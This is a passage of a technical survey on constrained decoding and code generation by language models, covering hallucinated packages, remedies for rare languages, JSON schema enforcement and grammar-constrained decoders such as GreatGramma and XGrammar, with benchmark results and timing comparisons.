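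The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the library's source code and adds the relevant parts to the prompt. This provides the real names, but Ou and colleagues argue that source code alone rarely shows how its author meant the parts to work together. They instead turn the library into training data. A program maps which files and functions depend on which, and they train the model on the source code with dependent files placed together. They then train it on questions about these dependencies, including some about invented functions, and on coding tasks made from the library's tests. One model trained this way on several unfamiliar codebases solved 36.0% of new tasks at the first attempt, more than any alternative they tried.

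Models also invent the names of whole packages, which are libraries that a program downloads from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Those models are old now, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

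Checking whether a package exists in the registry blocks an invented name only until someone registers it, which an attacker may do to spread malicious code. A list of approved packages and versions avoids this weakness, but someone has to maintain it and decide whom to trust.

### Remedies for scarce data

The easiest remedy is to put the language's grammar in the prompt. Mora, Wong and colleagues say in *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code* that this works well for simple languages. But the grammar leaves out semantic rules, such as having to declare a name before using it, and the model can still break the grammar's own rules.

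Mora and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 for UCLID5, a language for modelling and verifying systems that has only hundreds of public examples. They first asked models to solve UCLID5 tasks in Python with an imaginary verification library, and studied what the models wrote. From this they designed a small subset of Python that models produce naturally and that a program can translate into UCLID5. Their system then works as follows:

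1. The model writes a solution in the Python subset.
2. A repair program fixes what it can. If the code sets `x = 0` without declaring `x`, for example, the program adds a declaration of `x` as an integer.
3. Where it cannot work out a fix, it leaves a hole, and the model fills in the hole.
4. Once no holes remain, a compiler translates the result into UCLID5.

With this system, 84.8% of outputs parsed, compared with 12.1% for GPT-4 Turbo with examples in the prompt and 9.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on UCLID5. Two years later, agents applied the same principle without being asked when they wrote Python generators for Brainfuck.

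Output that parses can still be wrong. One task described a traffic light that responds to waiting pedestrians. The system's solution passed every compiler check but declared `pedestrian` as a `var`, which makes it part of the traffic light. It should have been an `input`, which is for things the traffic light does not control. Repair rules can add a missing declaration, but they cannot be used to determine whether the task calls for `var` or `input`.

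Another remedy targets the errors that a particular model makes. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) observed that a model tends to repeat a small number of mistakes. In MLIR, a language that compilers use internally, Qwen2.5-7B kept calling a nonexistent operator, `torch.aten.softmax`. Their method collects 50 outputs from the model, runs them through the compiler and groups the failures by error message. A larger model then writes short Python filters, each of which recognises one mistake in a partial output. The method keeps a filter only if it catches failed outputs and accepts the valid ones. If a filter matches during generation, the output stops and the model tries again with that path blocked.

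For MLIR, the filters caught between 49% and 85% of bad outputs, depending on the model. The benefit depends on how often the model fails in the first place. If a share b of its outputs are bad and the filters catch a share c of those, and reject nothing valid, then the share of bad outputs among those that get through is

b(1 − c) / (1 − bc)

For a model that fails half the time, this comes to 34% at the lower catch rate and 13% at the higher one.

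Such a filter set is neither sound nor complete, because it misses mistakes that did not appear in the sample and may block valid code that the model rarely writes. One filter for TypeScript rejects any output that starts with a space, which is legal, because the model almost never wrote anything useful after one. The filters also have to be learned separately for each model. On average, they caught 69.4% of bad MLIR outputs from the model they were learned from and 24.4% of those from other models.

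### Whether scarcity is temporary

One natural objection is that documentation, tools and synthetic data will fill these gaps. Recent results give this considerable support. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026, introduced MultiLangBench, in which a model must build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. Daws (2026) writes in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* that the model passed an average of 87.4% of the tests.

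A manual and a way to run programs can also help a lot. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models a puzzle game about programming tiny processors in the game's own language. The models had the manual but not the public leaderboard, where players had been improving their solutions for a decade. Within 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle, the models found 133 solutions with a new best trade-off between speed and size, including three outright speed records. Some players' programs may have been in the training text, but these solutions were new to the leaderboard.

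Synthetic data also works if something can check it. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues generated training sets for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket by translating code from better-known languages. As Mora and colleagues point out, this requires a model that can already translate into the rare language. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, took on a harder case, FORM, a language that physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. Without documentation, none of the open-weight models tested wrote a valid FORM program for any of 100 tasks. Chargeishvili had one of them write about 10,000 candidate programs from detailed instructions, kept those that FORM could run, and had another model check that they followed the instructions. Some tutorial programs and questions about the language brought the total to 4,633 examples. Training an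 8-billion-parameter model on them took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

Afterwards, 83.0% of the small model's programs ran. On the 89 tasks with a single correct result, it produced exactly that result in 18.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for the best of the larger models with documentation in the prompt. Many of the instructions left details open, so these figures understate both models' ability. On 664 fully specified tasks, which were more like most of its training data, the small model scored 97.7%. It therefore learned the syntax quickly, but learned the meaning mainly for the kinds of task it was trained on.

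The objection is largely right about public languages. A strong agent can probably learn to use a language that has an interpreter and a manual, and developers can generate as much checked practice material as they want for the next model. But in most of these cases, the missing knowledge came from a program that runs or checks code, so the cases are better evidence for adding a checker than for relying on pre-training.

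Private code is less likely to catch up, because a company's internal library stays out of public training text. OpenAI notes that older business systems often have incomplete documentation and rules recorded only in the code. New libraries also keep appearing, and old ones change. A model working from memory may call a function that the last update removed, but an agent can look up the current version of a library each time it writes code.

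## JSON documents that must match a schema

JSON is nearly the opposite of a rare language. Its grammar is tiny, and models have seen vast amounts of it. A JSON value is a string, a number, `true`, `false`, `null`, a list in square brackets or an object in curly brackets, which pairs field names with values. Lists and objects can contain one another to any depth. What changes from one use to the next is the schema, a description of the fields that a particular program expects. Programmers usually write it in JSON Schema, a standard language that is itself JSON. Here is a schema for ordering T-shirts:

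```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "size":  {"enum": ["S", "M", "L"]},
    "count": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 99},
    "gift":  {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["size", "count", "gift"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The document `{"size":"M","count":2,"gift":true}` matches the schema. Writing `"count":"2"` breaks it because the quotation marks turn the number into text. Setting `count` to 100 or leaving out `gift` also breaks it. The result is still valid JSON in all three cases.

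Models write JSON that must match a schema whenever they use tools. To place an order, for example, the model writes the arguments as JSON, and ordinary software passes them to the shop's program. Companies also use models to turn invoices or medical records into database entries. If the model writes `"count":"two"` where a program expects a number, the program may crash or store the wrong thing, even though a person would understand the entry.

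### When the schema is only in the prompt

The simplest approach is to paste the schema into the prompt, check the reply and ask again if it fails. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models this way. All nine answered trivia questions, and six also answered finance questions. For each question, the model listed the people and things involved, collected facts about them, and wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, and the prompt asked for JSON only. If a reply failed, the model received the error message and had up to three more attempts.

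| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | code fence around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | code fence around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | returned a schema, not a document |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | text too long |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | identifier in the wrong form |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | text too long |
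| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | identifier in the wrong form |

Across the study, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts (28.2%) failed. Haiku accounts for 878 of those failures, and without it the failure rate is 9.3%.

Code fences caused 60.5% of the failures, even though the prompt forbade them. A code fence is a line of three backticks before and after a piece of code, which makes a chat window display it neatly. Fences are easy to strip automatically, but when Verma did so, only 48.0% of the fenced replies matched the schema. Nearly all the others contained text that was too long.

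The models almost never wrote malformed JSON. Every fenced reply parsed once the fence was removed, and the only reply that Verma classed as a plain parsing error was empty. The models mostly broke limits specific to these schemas. One field allowed 250 characters, but Sonnet 4.6 wrote between 251 and 315. Identifiers had to start with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`. These results fit the validity bound, under which common syntax is easy to learn. Character limits are probably harder because tokens obscure the number of characters.

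These rates depend heavily on the schema. When Verma rechecked Sonnet 4.6's stored replies against a version of the schema with higher length limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

Retrying fixed 679 of the 704 failed first attempts. Haiku produced 24 of the remaining 25 failures, and in all 24 the same field was too long on every attempt. The first error message reported only that the reply did not parse, because the code fence kept the validator from checking the field's length. Stripping the fence before validating would have given the model the length error sooner, though Verma did not test whether that helps.

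### From a schema to a table of allowed tokens

Masking can prevent all of these failures, including the fences. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes the standard method, which prepares a table of allowed tokens before the model writes anything. For the T-shirt schema, it works as follows.

1. Translate the schema into a regular expression, which *SGLang* (2023) notes can represent common formats such as JSON schemas:

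   `\{"size":"(S|M|L)","count":[1-9][0-9]?,"gift":(true|false)\}`

   The part `[1-9][0-9]?` means a digit from 1 to 9, optionally followed by one more digit. The backslashes mark ordinary curly brackets.

2. Convert the expression into a finite-state machine. This has a fixed set of states and reads one character at a time, and the current state and the character together determine the next state, written δ(q, c). Some states are accepting, meaning that the text may end there.

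3. Find the live states, from which some sequence of characters leads to an accepting state.

4. For every state q and every token v in the vocabulary, run the machine through the characters of v. If δ*(q, v) is the state it reaches, the allowed tokens are

   V(q) = { v : δ*(q, v) is live }

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) uses this definition and also stores δ*(q, v) in the table.

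5. During generation, look up the row for the current state, mask every other token, let the model choose, and move to the state stored for the chosen token.

Suppose the model has just written `{"size":"M","count":`. This part of the table covers six possible tokens, with a dash for each one that the mask blocks:

| State | `0` | `7` | `12` | `123` | `,"` | `"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no digit yet | – | B | C | – | – | – |
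| B: one digit | C | C | – | – | D | – |
| C: two digits | – | – | – | – | D | – |

The token `12` moves the machine directly from state A to state C because it contains two digits. States A, B and C don't allow a quotation mark, so the model cannot write the count as text. In state D, the next name must be `gift`. The model can produce the end token only after the final curly bracket.

Step 4 is slow, but it happens once per schema. After that, each position needs a lookup instead of a test of every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, the model in Willard and Louf's experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Willard and Louf's library, Outlines, typically took 3.5 to 8 seconds to prepare a schema.

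Masking can make generation faster. Once the model has chosen a size, the next characters must be `","count":`, so software can insert them without running the model. Guidance, an engine that does this, averaged about 6.4 milliseconds per token on schemas for tool calls, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

The regular expression is sound, since everything it accepts matches the schema, but it is far from complete. It rejects spaces between fields and the value `2.0`, which JSON Schema counts as an integer. It also requires the fields to appear in one order, although JSON objects are unordered.

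If fields can appear in any order, the machine has to track which ones the model has already written, and it can only do this through its state. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that an object with k required fields in any order can need at least 2^k states, which is 8 for three fields and more than a million for twenty.

### What nesting adds

A schema can refer to itself. For example, a comment may have a list of replies, each of which is a comment with its own replies. No finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting, because it would have to track every open bracket and has only finitely many states. Setting a maximum depth helps only if the depth is small. With two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of d, Cao and colleagues' formula gives 2^(d+1) states, or 32 for a depth of four and about two million for a depth of twenty.

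The usual way to track nested brackets is with a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack. Each opening bracket adds an entry recording the state to resume from, and the matching closing bracket removes that entry. Because the stack can grow, the automaton can handle any depth of nesting without extra states.

However, the current state alone no longer determines which tokens are valid. Suppose the model has finished the fields of an inner object and could next generate the token `}}`, which closes both the inner and outer objects. This token is valid only if the outer object already has all its required fields, which depends on what the model wrote earlier. For each state, an engine can compute in advance which tokens are always valid or always invalid, but it must check the rest against the stack during generation.

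Cao and colleagues treat field order similarly. Their compiler tracks which fields have been written using one bit per field, so 20 fields need 20 bits rather than a million states. They built it for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once. It compiled all 2,495 of their tool-call test cases with fields in any order, while an optimised finite-state compiler compiled between 71% and 86%, depending on the model's vocabulary. Forcing a fixed order can also make the content less accurate. For one model, it cut accuracy on these calls from 82% to 37%.

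### Schemas that engines do not fully enforce

JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and an engine's guarantee covers only those it implements correctly. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. A schema counted as accepted if the engine processed it without an error, and as satisfied if the model's output then matched it. The hard schemas in the table came from GitHub and each had between 100 and 500 fields.

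| Engine | Tool calls: accepted | Tool calls: satisfied | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no masking | – | 90% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | – |

The results in the first five rows come from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own models. Some of the gap between the accepted and satisfied figures comes from time limits, which explain most of Outlines' failures. The figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since then, but support for simple tool calls was already good.

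The official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of tests, separates the kinds of failure better. XGrammar rejected schemas in 3 categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one document that breaks the schema. Guidance rejected schemas in 25 categories and allowed an invalid document in one. Guidance's behaviour is safer for most users, because a programmer sees the error from a rejected schema at once, while an engine that ignores a rule appears to work until it produces an invalid document.

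Newer versions still have this problem. Cao and colleagues gave XGrammar 0.2.8, in strict mode, 305 real schemas that their own compiler had rejected because of two difficult keywords. XGrammar accepted 298 of them. For 124 of those, a search found a complete document that XGrammar allowed but that violated the schema, and a standard validator confirmed each violation.

One keyword, `oneOf`, requires a value to match exactly one of several alternatives. In one schema the alternatives included "integer" and "number". The value `0` is both, so it breaks the rule, but XGrammar allowed it. Such rules are awkward to express in a grammar, which lists ways of building a text and has no direct way to exclude texts that also fit another pattern. The other keyword, `allOf`, requires a value to match every alternative. One schema with an `allOf` also required an object, but XGrammar accepted a bare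 `0`.

All 305 schemas were selected for difficulty from a pool of 5,754, so the 124 are not a random sample. The failure affects at least 2.2% of that pool, and perhaps more because the search was limited. Cao and colleagues also tested only what XGrammar would allow, and a model asked for an object would rarely write `0`, with or without a mask.

Running an ordinary validator on the finished document catches these errors and takes little compute. Many applications need a final check anyway, because JSON Schema cannot express some rules that relate several fields, such as a total that must equal the length of a list.

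### Valid documents with wrong values

Enforcing a schema perfectly does not guarantee that the values are correct. An order for 20 large shirts matches the T-shirt schema even if the customer asked for two small ones.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of error happens. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with the correct one. The sources were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings. All the models received the scans and meetings as text, so the results do not depend on how well they process images or audio.

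Every model's output matched the schema more than 84% of the time, but no model got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct and fewer than half of its documents were fully correct. The highest value accuracy was 83.0% on the encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on the scans and 23.7% on the meetings. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema validator could detect.

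The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the problem. An answer of "United States" gets no credit if the expected value is "American", and a list with the right items in the wrong order loses points. With partial credit for matching words, GPT-5.4's score rises from 79.8% to 86.9%, and the best score on the meetings rises from 23.7% to 46.4%. Many errors remain, particularly in long transcripts.

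Matching a schema and finding the right values seem to be fairly separate skills. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest pass rate, 84.5%, and 66.7% of its values were correct. Documents that fail the schema score zero for their values, so about 79% of the values were correct in the documents that passed. The same calculation gives about 80% for GPT-5.4. This comparison somewhat overstates GPT-OSS-20B's relative accuracy if the documents it failed were the harder ones.

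The main results come from prompts alone. In another test on the 115 meetings, Singh and colleagues also asked each model's provider to enforce the schema. The pass rate rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

A working mask should have brought all three pass rates close to 100%, and the paper does not explain why it didn't. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, since a document that stops halfway is invalid even if the engine masked every token correctly. The providers may also have enforced only part of each schema. GPT-5.4's fall is roughly seven meetings, so some of it may be due to chance.

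Masking improves the values in a model's output more when the model often gets the format wrong. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks, with and without masking. Every masked output matched its schema.

| Model | Parameters | Matched the schema, no mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
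| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 92.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only 14 tasks, one failure changes the schema figure by seven points, so the small differences between the masked scores mean little. But the improvement for the Llama models is large, and the masked 1-billion-parameter model easily beat the unmasked 3-billion-parameter one.

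The gains came from cases where the model produced the right value in the wrong format. When asked to read a receipt, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as strings, such as `"4.98"`. When the mask blocked the quotation mark, they wrote the correct number instead.

Another task needed two tool calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the first, with or without a mask. The schema required a list of at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. Raising the minimum to two would have forced a second call, but it would also have forced one on requests that need only a single call. It would not have ensured a useful email either. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar's mask, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

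## Enforcing a grammar when model tokens and language symbols do not line up

A mask for a JSON schema can work directly on characters. Programming languages have much larger grammars, which describe a program as a sequence of terminals that a lexer must first assemble from characters. A model generates tokens, and its tokenizer sets their boundaries without using the grammar. In an example from *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026), the SQL keyword `select` is split into two tokens, `sel` and `ect`. Other tokens hold one terminal, such as `true`, or two, such as `}]`. A checker must therefore allow `sel` wherever `select` is valid, because `ect` may follow, and it must check both brackets in `}]`.

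The longest-match rule makes this harder, because the lexer often needs the next character to determine where a symbol ends. Nagy and colleagues point out that `1 + 3` may continue as `1 + 34` or as `1 + 3 + 4`, where the 3 was already complete. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a similar example from a small language of bit operations. A model that has written `bv` may go on to write `bvand`, `bvor` or `bvlshr`. The lexer passes nothing to the parser until the name is complete, so the parser's state does not show which name is coming.

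### Early checkers and their errors

In 2021, PICARD ran a parser alongside a model writing SQL, and a year later Synchromesh could also handle tokens that span several terminals. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev explain in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) that such checkers may have to test the whole vocabulary at every position, which is very slow with a large grammar. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), Park, Zhou and D'Antoni timed the grammar mode of Outlines, which tests each token during generation, at 3 to 15 seconds per token.

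One shortcut is to allow only tokens that contain no more than one new terminal. The output still follows the grammar, but the model can't use tokens such as `},` and must produce the same text from token sequences it rarely saw in training. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested this on 400 school maths problems with answers in JSON. Mistral 7B solved 41.5% of them without a mask and 30.8% with the shortcut. With their own checker, DOMINO, which allows every valid token, it solved 41.8%. For each lexer state, DOMINO builds a tree in advance of the terminal sequences that tokens can spell. During generation, the parser removes the branches that the grammar forbids.

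SynCode (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) splits the output into complete terminals and an unfinished remainder. The parser lists the terminals that may come next, and a precomputed table gives the tokens that fit both the remainder and that list. To keep the table small, SynCode considers only the first two terminals in a token, so some invalid tokens get through. Ugare and colleagues prove that the algorithm never blocks a valid token, a property they call soundness but most of this literature calls completeness. However, Park and colleagues found that the software blocked valid tokens in Go with all three vocabularies they tried. The fault may have been in the code, since the proof covered only the algorithm.

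Other fast checkers also had faults. Park and colleagues report preprocessing that never finished on simple grammars. The version of XGrammar they tested failed to compile their Java grammar, and it crashed or looped forever while generating Python and Go. In JSON Schema tests that Geng and colleagues ran in January 2025, llama.cpp blocked valid documents in 18 of 45 categories, Outlines in 16, Guidance in 7 and XGrammar in 5. Arjmandi found a more worrying fault in an earlier version of GRID, a checker for company databases. Its cache could reuse one database's results for another, and so offer names from the wrong database to the model.

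Engines have improved since. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, from August 2026, tested several on 1,000 real programs in each of Java, Go and SQL, and a newer version of XGrammar accepted at least 99.7% in every language. Formatron accepted only about 67% of the SQL programs because it rejected names that a query gives to its own columns. Since all the programs were valid, the test could show only whether an engine rejected valid programs, not whether it would accept invalid ones.

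### GreatGramma

Park and colleagues built their checker, GreatGramma, from standard automata, partly to make such mistakes less likely. It does most of its work before generation:

1. It combines the regular expressions for all the terminals into one finite-state machine, the lexer automaton. The state of this machine records what kind of symbol is unfinished. In the grammar of sums, for example, one state means "partway through a number".
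2. It runs every token through the machine from every state and records the terminals that the token completes, plus one terminal that the unfinished text could still become. Bhat and colleagues call this sequence a head. Partway through a number, the token `+` completes the number N and begins a plus sign, so its head is N `+`. The token `2` only makes the number longer, so its head is N.
3. It inverts the table, so that each state and head lead to a list of tokens. The tokens `1`, `2` and `12` all have the head N, and the parser needs to test that head only once.
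4. It sorts the heads for each combination of lexer state and parser state. The parser is a pushdown automaton, as for nested JSON. If it can read a head starting from an empty stack, it can read it from any stack, because extra entries underneath make no difference. If it fails even when it ignores the stack, no stack will help. Only the remaining heads need a test during generation.

At each position, the checker starts with the tokens whose heads the parser can always read. It then tests the stack-dependent heads against the current stack and adds the tokens whose heads the parser can read.

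For sums, the parser is either waiting for a value or has just read one. While waiting, it accepts a number, or an opening bracket, which adds an entry to the stack. After a value, it accepts a plus sign, or a closing bracket, which removes an entry.

Suppose the output so far is `1`. The lexer is still holding an unfinished number, so the parser has received nothing. Its stack is empty, and it is waiting for a value. If the output is `(1`, the lexer is in the same state and the parser is again waiting for a value, but the stack has one entry.

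| Token | Head | Readable | After `1` | After `(1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2` or `12` | N | always | allowed | allowed |
| `+` or `1+` | N `+` | always | allowed | allowed |
| `(` | N `(` | never | blocked | blocked |
| `)` | N `)` | with an open bracket | blocked | allowed |
| `)+` | N `)` `+` | with an open bracket | blocked | allowed |

To read N `)`, the parser takes the number and must then remove an entry from the stack. The checker therefore blocks `)` after `1`, when the stack has nothing to remove, and allows it after `(1`, when the stack has one entry.

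The end token needs similar care because the last symbol may still be in the lexer. Arjmandi gives the example of a query ending in `FROM t`. The parser has not yet received the name `t`, so a checker that used only the parser's stack would wrongly reject the end token. The checker must first complete the pending symbol and then test whether the parser can accept.

Testing heads instead of tokens saves a lot of work with a real vocabulary. Arjmandi reports that GRID, which groups tokens in a similar way, needed about 150 tests per position instead of about 25,000. GreatGramma took 25 to 35 seconds to prepare simplified Go, Java and Python grammars for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and up to about four minutes for one of 152,000. SynCode took between 9 and 54 minutes for the same grammars and vocabularies.

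GreatGramma's lexer looks only one character ahead and does not consult the parser, which rules out some ordinary code. The Java generic type `List<List<T>>` ends with two closing brackets, but the longest-match rule combines them into `>>`, the bit-shift operator. Park and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests because their Java grammar had no generic types. They suggest letting the lexer produce both readings and having the parser choose.

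### The proof in Lean and the bug it exposed

In November 2026, Bhat and colleagues, two of whom had helped design GreatGramma, proved its algorithm correct in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof that covers a grammar checker for language models from end to end. Let text(w) be the characters that a token sequence w spells and L the set of strings in the grammar. For every viable w and every token v:

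- the checker allows v exactly when text(wvu) belongs to L for some token sequence u
- the checker allows the end token exactly when text(w) belongs to L

"Exactly when" means that the checker is both sound and complete. The theorem does not guarantee that the model will ever choose the end token. In Ugare and colleagues' experiments, SynCode removed 96% of syntax errors from Python and Go code, and the remaining errors were in programs that reached the length limit.

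The proof rests on four main assumptions:

- No terminal matches the empty string.
- Every single character is also a token.
- The lexer and the parser have no dead ends, so every state they reach can still lead to acceptance.
- Some whitespace character always ends the symbol before it, and the parser ignores that character.

Because of the whitespace assumption, GreatGramma needs to look only one terminal past the current token. Suppose a grammar requires two numbers in a row. After `1`, the parser can accept another number, but without a separator every further digit would join the first number and the second could never begin. The checker would have allowed a prefix that the model could not complete. With a separator, the model can write `1 2`. In general, separators let the lexer produce any sequence of terminals that the parser may require later.

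The separator must work everywhere in the language. For a small JSON grammar, Bhat and colleagues used the line break rather than a space, because a space inside a quoted string is part of the string.

Python has no obvious separator that the parser can ignore. Spaces at the start of a line determine which statements belong to a loop or a function, spaces elsewhere may be part of a string, and a line break usually ends a statement. YAML, a format for configuration files, also uses indentation for structure. Bhat and colleagues therefore warn that the theorem may not apply to these languages. GreatGramma did run on a simplified Python grammar in the original tests, but running without trouble on a few programs is much weaker evidence than the proof.

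Writing the proof exposed a bug in the published lexer. To let the end token come first, Park and colleagues had allowed it whenever the lexer automaton was in its start state, but some automata return to that state in the middle of a symbol. For example, the pattern `(ab)*a` matches strings such as `a`, `aba` and `ababa`. Its automaton leaves the start state on `a` and returns on `b`, so the checker allowed the output to end after `ab`, which is not a complete symbol. The corrected version has a separate start state that the automaton never re-enters. The bug does not appear with the grammar of sums, because none of its symbols leads back to the start state.

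The theorem applies to the version of the checker written in Lean, which was designed for simple proofs rather than speed, and one of its searches can take exponential time. The theorem also assumes that the lexer and parser are correct, so it does not rule out mistakes in translating a language's official grammar. In the *Parser Stack Classification* tests, all the system's errors came from the lexer, which it reused from GreatGramma. Some tokenizers split one Unicode character across several tokens, which the lexer did not handle, and in rare cases the lexer needed more than one character of lookahead.

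### Keeping several readings alive

Bouayad has a different solution for languages such as Python. His engine extends Tree-sitter, a parsing tool that code editors use, and keeps every possible reading of an unfinished symbol until later text shows which is correct. After `1 + 3`, it keeps one reading in which 3 is complete and the parser has received it, and another in which the number continues. If the next token is `4`, the engine drops the first reading. Each reading has its own lexer state and place in the parser's stacks, and the engine merges readings that become identical.

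Tree-sitter handles indentation with a separate scanner, written in C to read a complete file. If the text runs out while the scanner is counting spaces, Bouayad's engine suspends it and resumes from the same instruction when the next token arrives.

Like Li and colleagues' decoder, the engine tests the model's chosen token first and tries another only if that one fails. A token passes if at least one reading is still possible after it.

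Bouayad describes the engine as sound and complete for everything Tree-sitter can express, but acknowledges one approximation in an appendix. In some languages, the engine may block a few valid tokens when a word is unfinished and the grammar allows a keyword but not an ordinary name at that point. The argument for correctness is also informal, with no machine-checked proof and no test of how often the engine's output parses. This leaves considerable doubt about its correctness, especially since GreatGramma's much simpler lexer had a bug. The design does address a real gap, because it does not require a whitespace character that the parser ignores.

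### Training a model to write grammar symbols

The same paper includes a fine-tuning method that does not use the engine. It parses source files and inserts grammar symbols into the text as tags, such as `<statement>` before a statement. These tags are meant to help the model plan the code that follows.

Making the model predict every tag did not help. On Python, StarCoder2-3B, a code model with 3 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.77 per token after ordinary fine-tuning and about 0.82 with all the tags. Bouayad therefore trained the model to choose which tags to keep. An added output layer gives each tag a probability of being kept. For each file, training draws four versions with different tags and gives more weight to those with higher probability under the model, after correcting for how likely each selection was. The loss on Python fell to 0.66. Across ten languages, the loss was 11.6%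 lower on average than with ordinary fine-tuning, with reductions ranging from 8.9% in Haskell to 14.9% in C.

A fall in loss from 0.77 to 0.66 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from about 46% to about 51%, but it is weak evidence that the output is more often valid. Most of a code model's uncertainty is probably about which of several valid continuations the programmer chose, so the loss can fall a lot with little change in the number of syntax errors, as in Samant's bug-repair experiment. Bouayad did not measure how many generated programs parsed or passed tests, and left using the engine to check the model's tags for future work.

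### The cost per token

A large grammar no longer has to slow generation much. *Parser Stack Classification* timed five checkers on a single processor thread with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The figures are average times per mask, in milliseconds.

| Checker | Java | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Formatron | 394 | failed |
| XGrammar | 310 | 26 |
| GreatGramma | 21 | 8.6 |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 | 0.07 |
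| Parser stack classification | 0.0024 | 0.0023 |

LLGuidance is the engine inside Guidance. The paper's own method is the fastest. It relies on a theorem that, for any given token, the combinations of lexer state and parser stack that permit it form a regular language. A finite-state machine can therefore read the stack once and reach a precomputed mask, as with the tables for JSON schemas, without running the parser on candidate tokens.

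The new method shifts work from generation to preparation. Preparing a JSON schema took about 28 seconds and 3 GiB of memory on average, Java took 8 minutes and 41 GiB, and SQL took 78 minutes and 255 GiB. This is reasonable for a programming language, because one person can prepare the grammar for a vocabulary and share the result. LLGuidance is the better choice for a schema that an application will use only a few times, because the new method recovers its preparation time only after about 25 seconds of generation with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

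Arjmandi reports a similar speed for GRID on SQL, with a median of 0.004 to 0.007 milliseconds per mask. In a full system under load, GRID added 1.5% to the time per token. Arjmandi works for the company that makes GRID, a commercial product, but the speeds are plausible given the other results.

How much a mask delays the output depends on whether the processor can compute it while the graphics chip runs the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a JSON constraint slowed vLLM, a popular program for serving models, by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27, though it had predicted a factor of at least 2. With eight requests at once, Qwen3-8B dropped from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063. At 1,155 tokens per second, each step for the eight requests takes about 7 milliseconds, so a checker that needs 21 milliseconds for a single mask would hold up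 every step, while one that needs a few microseconds would cause almost no delay. Chavan measured even smaller overheads with XGrammar on JSON, between 1.6% and 3.7% for most of the small models tested, compared with 9% to 13% for Outlines.

Engines that search the vocabulary at every step can still be slow on complex grammars. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shrinks that search in advance, cutting delays by a factor of up to 75. On the hardest grammars, an overhead of about 1.2 to 2 times remained.

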